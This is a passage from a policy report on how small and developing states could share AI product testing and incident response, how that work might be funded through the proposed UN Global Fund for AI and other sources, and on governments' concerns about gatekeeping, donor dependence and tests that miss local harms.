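The shared unit can do most of the technical work, but each government needs somebody who can make decisions and reach people at home.

| Function | What the shared unit can do | What stays in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a product | Run the software and check the grading | Collect questions from local nurses and set the pass mark |
| Purchasing | Draft clauses and negotiate for several buyers | Sign the contract, withhold payment or end it |
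| Register of systems | Design a common form | Find out what each ministry uses |
| Suspending a system | Supply evidence and advice | Issue the order and defend it in court |
| Emergencies | Answer technical questions at any hour | Wake the people who can switch the system off |

A treaty could transfer some legal powers to a regional institute, much as several eastern Caribbean countries have given a joint authority the job of overseeing aviation safety. The treaty would take time to negotiate, and each state's courts would have to accept the result. The transfer would also be harder to justify for AI than for aircraft. Grounding an unsafe plane is a fairly technical decision, but switching off a benefits system means deciding how thousands of people will get their money next week. Voters can hold their own minister responsible for that decision more easily than an official in another country.

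The emergency line is easier to share, though only in part. If the six contact officers each worked alone, no country would have cover at night. Together with the twelve specialists, they could staff a single regional number around the clock. Whoever answered would still need a current list of officials in each country, and each contact officer would need a deputy, perhaps in the police or the computer security team. Otherwise the regional unit could confirm at 2 a.m. that a chatbot was recommending a dangerous dose but be unable to get it suspended because the only Barbadian official with the power to do so was on holiday.

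## Who pays, who sets the terms, and what states fear

By the estimate above, six small states sharing a twelve-person testing unit would each pay about $194,000 a year. UN officials hope to raise thousands of times as much for AI in developing countries. Most of that money would help countries adopt AI rather than check it, and so far the funding exists mainly as targets and appeals.

### The Global Fund for AI

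A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. The following July, Guterres outlined the fund in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), suggesting that it start with $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions, mostly from governments and foundations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July 2026 he promised to present recommendations soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In November, allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal. None of these accounts names a donor or reports a payment.

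The fund would give each country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy and a part in international cooperation. These are mostly what a country needs to use AI. Officials would learn enough to write laws, and in a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres included safety standards among the gaps his financing plan would narrow. But his list of essentials omits product testing and incident response. The aim is to move countries in two to four years from a stage he calls "AI nascent" to one he calls "AI experimenters". A country can reach the second stage by running pilot projects in clinics and schools, even if it has nobody who can test them.

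Safety governance would need only a small share of the $3 billion fund. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked or small islands. Giving each a share in a testing unit, at $194,000 a year per state, would cost about $18 million a year, or $71 million over four years, which is 2.4% of the fund. Ethiopia would need far more than an island of 300,000 people, but even an average of $1 million per state per year would take only 12% of the fund over four years. A few donors could therefore pay for safety governance without waiting for the rest of the $3 billion.

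A bigger difficulty is that testers need salaries every year, while Guterres suggests that the fund could close once it had met its goals. If the money stopped in the fifth year, they would probably leave. The fund could pay the whole cost in the first year and reduce its payment by a quarter of that amount each year, so that governments would know from the start when they had to take over.

#### Ways to raise and spend it

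Guterres suggests that large technology companies donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the lowest rate, $180 billion of transactions would raise the $18 million a year for testing units. Raising the $3 billion he wants for AI would take $6 trillion of transactions, even at the highest rate. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That charge took almost two decades to raise less than he wants for AI, and technology companies could stop donating at any time.

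Bonds could bring in money faster. For vaccines, donor governments sign pledges to pay over 10–20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. This arrangement suits a data centre, which costs a lot at the start, better than an office that needs roughly the same amount every year.

A creditor could also cancel part of a country's debt in return for equal spending on AI capacity. Guterres's examples of milestones for such a deal are installing computing power, training a set number of AI professionals and writing a national strategy. A country could reach all three without testing any products. It would be better to pay when a ministry obtains a graded test of an unfamiliar chatbot within four weeks, or when its duty officer answers a call at night. The first payment should not depend on such a test, because a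 country whose only engineer had resigned could fail it and lose the money it needed to hire another.

Training has the same measurement problem. Guterres praises a German course that teaches officials, among other things, to write guidelines for buying AI. He reports that more than 87% of its graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. It would be more useful to know how many of their ministries later rejected or fixed a faulty product.

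### Other sources of money

| Source | Sum | Status by late 2026 | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion target | Proposed | Adoption |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | No figure reported | Appeal to investors and donors | AI capacity in general |
| Trust fund for participation | No figure given | Proposed | Attending international talks |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Announced in 2025 | Adoption |
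| Development banks | Varies by project | Already financing some projects | Adoption |
| American Pax Fund | Three agreements of $1–50 million each | Invited applications in July | Supply chains |

Large funding announcements are weak evidence that money will follow. Guterres found that several recent announcements did not identify a clear source of funding. He also calculated that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from the regional and charitable schemes announced so far, even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill said he expected pledges as well as calls to action, according to UN News. The Call to Action appealed for investment, but Xinhua's account of that appeal gave no sum and no separate amount for safety.

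Development banks and private investors have a reason to prefer funding AI adoption, because a data centre can earn money to repay a loan and a testing office usually cannot. *WIF looks to unlock capital for development* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 UN Trade and Development's World Investment Forum produced new tools to attract finance for AI infrastructure. *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* (Militzer, 2026) argues that development banks must rethink how they finance AI in poorer countries.

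It would help if lenders included money for safety in the loans they make for AI adoption. If a bank lent a government $50 million for hospital software that uses AI, it could set aside 1% for testing. That $500,000 would cover one state's share of the regional unit for about two and a half years. The borrower would have slightly less to spend on software, but the bank would be less likely to finance a product that the hospitals had to switch off.

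The trust fund that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay propose has a narrower purpose. Like the fund that supports the UN's climate science panel, it would help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money take part in meetings. Assuming $5,000 a trip, sending two people from each of the 92 vulnerable states to two meetings a year would cost about $1.8 million. This is the cheapest proposal in the table, but it would not provide any testers. It would also need a lasting forum, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Global Dialogue, in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

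### What governments and campaigners want

In the written submissions that the ITU summarised, governments, unlike most other groups, ranked capacity-building above safety. This does not mean they are indifferent to safety, because "capacity-building" could mean training officials to test a chatbot or training doctors to use it. A country with very little computing power also has an obvious reason to begin with access. According to Gill, as reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors between them.

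Speeches at the UN in September 2026 show the disagreement more clearly. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of 11 governments outside China and the Western AI powers.

Several governments wanted more influence over the rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Mottley said that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in them. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed instead to the G7's existing Hiroshima process.

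Other states focused on access. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable tools. The Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the proposed capacity fund and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub that would exclude no country from AI's basic benefits, and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

Nigeria and Argentina were more suspicious of safety rules. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," though he acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents. Limiting liability is hard to reconcile with Mottley's view that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank.

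Pakistan took a position in between. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council briefing during the General Assembly's high-level week that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", with a few countries or companies controlling access to the technology.

Those calls have substantial support. That week, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and 22 leaders backed it at the start. By late November, 32 states (about a sixth of the UN's members) and the European Commission had signed, according to Gill.

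Civil society groups from the Global South object to who profits from AI, as well as to slow access. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the forum and the Global South Alliance argue that the present AI order lacks legitimacy because a handful of American and Chinese companies profit from poorer countries' labour, minerals, energy and water. The two coalitions want publicly owned computing power, an end to corporate impunity and "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate talks under which every country has duties but those with more power and wealth do more.

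A baseline of abilities could satisfy many of these governments. It would give Bangladesh trained staff without preventing Nigeria from using AI as it wished. Heavier duties for states that host developers would fit the coalitions' principle. The baseline would not settle the argument over liability or satisfy campaigners who want to change who owns the technology.

### The United States and China as suppliers

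The American government's approach puts adoption first. In Geneva, the American representative, Katie Strickland, emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. An executive order from June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it rules out compulsory licensing. In September, President Trump played down the risks of AI, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The United States is therefore unlikely to accept binding duties as a host state soon.

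The United States does offer other countries partnerships. Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories, including Costa Rica and Panama. At the initiative's June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. The initiative's Pax Fund uses money from an American law that supports chip production. The fund's first project, a system for tracking and speeding up shipments through Panama's ports, may help the country's economy but will not help a clinic there test a chatbot.

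China presents itself as the partner of developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. Mills describes most of them as low- and middle-income. Signatories often have to ratify such an agreement before they become members. China also released an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing and security governance. It has nominated a centre for the UN's capacity-building network, as more than 20 countries had done by July.

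Neither country's programme includes much safety testing. The closest to an exception may be an initiative by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has asked organisations worldwide to pool their test sets and evaluation skills. A small state could use such a pool if it also had tests from elsewhere for Chinese models.

Many governments have avoided choosing between the United States and China. Mills reports that more than 120 countries co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on trustworthy AI in March 2024, and that more than 140 co-sponsored a Chinese one on capacity-building that July. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have co-sponsored both. Those states could ask each power for specific help, such as test results in local languages or a month with an experienced engineer, instead of accepting whatever it prefers to supply.

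### Fear of a new gate

Dar was talking about slowing frontier development, but a baseline could also restrict countries' access to advanced chips. Suppose that by 2029 most states have a published level. American officials deciding which countries may buy the chips might use that level as a convenient test. They could then refuse a country because nobody answered its incident line at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, even though that is very weak evidence of whether smugglers would resell the chips. Something similar happens in finance, where investors withdraw money from countries on the FATF's grey list even though the FATF does not ask them to.

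Supporters of a baseline can reply that governments already withhold AI without one. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models, and Kerry argued in a Brookings commentary that it damaged American hopes of exporting AI, as the references in Tanner and colleagues show. An agreed minimum might help importing states, since a country that had met it could challenge a supplier who called it unprepared. Some conditions are also reasonable, such as a developer asking a government that will run a closed model on its own servers how it will prevent the model from being stolen.

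Macron's proposal would make market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call. The condition would apply to companies, so a country that only imports AI would not have to prove anything. But the proposal could hurt poorer countries that want to export AI. If accepting the principles meant paying for outside tests, a Kenyan start-up that wanted to sell in France might not be able to afford them, while OpenAI easily could.

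To reduce the danger, governments could agree that nobody may deny a state models, chips, loans or trade because of its level. Suppliers could still ask for checks directly related to a product, such as a review of the security of the servers that will run it.

This rule gives up the kind of pressure that helps make aviation oversight work. Without that pressure, some governments may stay at level 0 for years, and their own citizens will bear most of the risk. The rule would also be only a promise unless governments put it in a treaty, and an American official could still read the published levels before making a decision and cite other grounds for it. Even so, the rule seems worthwhile for importing states, because losing access to chips would not help anyone learn to test a chatbot.

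### Fear of dependence on a donor

Companies have commercial reasons to help. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South, where Microsoft would like more customers. Under Guterres's financing plan, companies would provide services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

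The regional unit for six small states would spend $144,000 a year on computing and access to models. If a cloud company donated all of this, the gift would cover only 12% of the unit's budget, but most software tests would stop without it. The company could end the donation after three years, or its home government could order it to. In the meantime, the unit's testers might hesitate to fail the company's own chatbot.

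Refusing the gift would not make the states independent, however, because they would still have to rent computers, quite possibly from the same company. Donated tools differ in how much control they give the donor. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, its free evaluation software, a ministry could keep using its copy, but computing credits are worthless once the supplier closes the account.

The states could accept donations on three conditions:

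- The unit keeps enough money in reserve to pay for six months of computing. This would take $72,000 once, or $12,000 per state.
- It stores its questions, answers and scores in ordinary files that other software can read. An engineer might need a few days to set this up.
- Somebody else tests the donor's products. If that took two outside specialists four weeks, at the unit's own rate of pay, it would cost about $9,000 per product.

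Some companies would withdraw their offers if they could not tie them to their own products. Each state would then have to pay up to $24,000 a year, which is the most its independence would cost. Accepting credits from both an American and a Chinese company would spread the risk further, but the unit's engineers would have to maintain two systems.

### Fear of standards that miss local harms

People tend to test for the harms they know about, and most of the people who can test advanced models work in a few countries. An English-language bias test can leave out caste, for example. A speaker in a session transcribed by the United Nations said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The speaker argued that those with the most computing power have more influence over which risks, benchmarks and languages count.

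But many harms don't need to be defined locally. Ten times the right dose of a malaria drug is dangerous everywhere, and a Malawian ministry would gain little by writing its own rule about it. Tests written locally are also not necessarily better, because a government that uses facial recognition against protesters is unlikely to include a question about that.

De Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every state gives the UN legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. For example, all 193 governments might accept a duty to "test for bias" but never agree on which biases to test for.

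They would not have to settle it if part of every test were written locally. For a 300-question test of a medical chatbot, a ministry could take 100 questions from a shared set and have nurses, patients and independent local groups write the other 200. Independent groups matter because they can ask questions the government would prefer to leave out. The shared questions would cover harms that are much the same everywhere. Officials from poorer states could help choose those questions if the trust fund paid for their travel.

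The ministry would still learn as much about its own chatbot, but comparing countries would be harder. With 100 shared questions instead of 300, the margin of error around a result of 50% grows from about 6 points to 10. Two countries' results would have to differ by about 14 points, instead of 8, before anyone could be confident that the difference was real. That is a small loss for a health ministry deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but it would matter more to a donor that wanted to rank countries.
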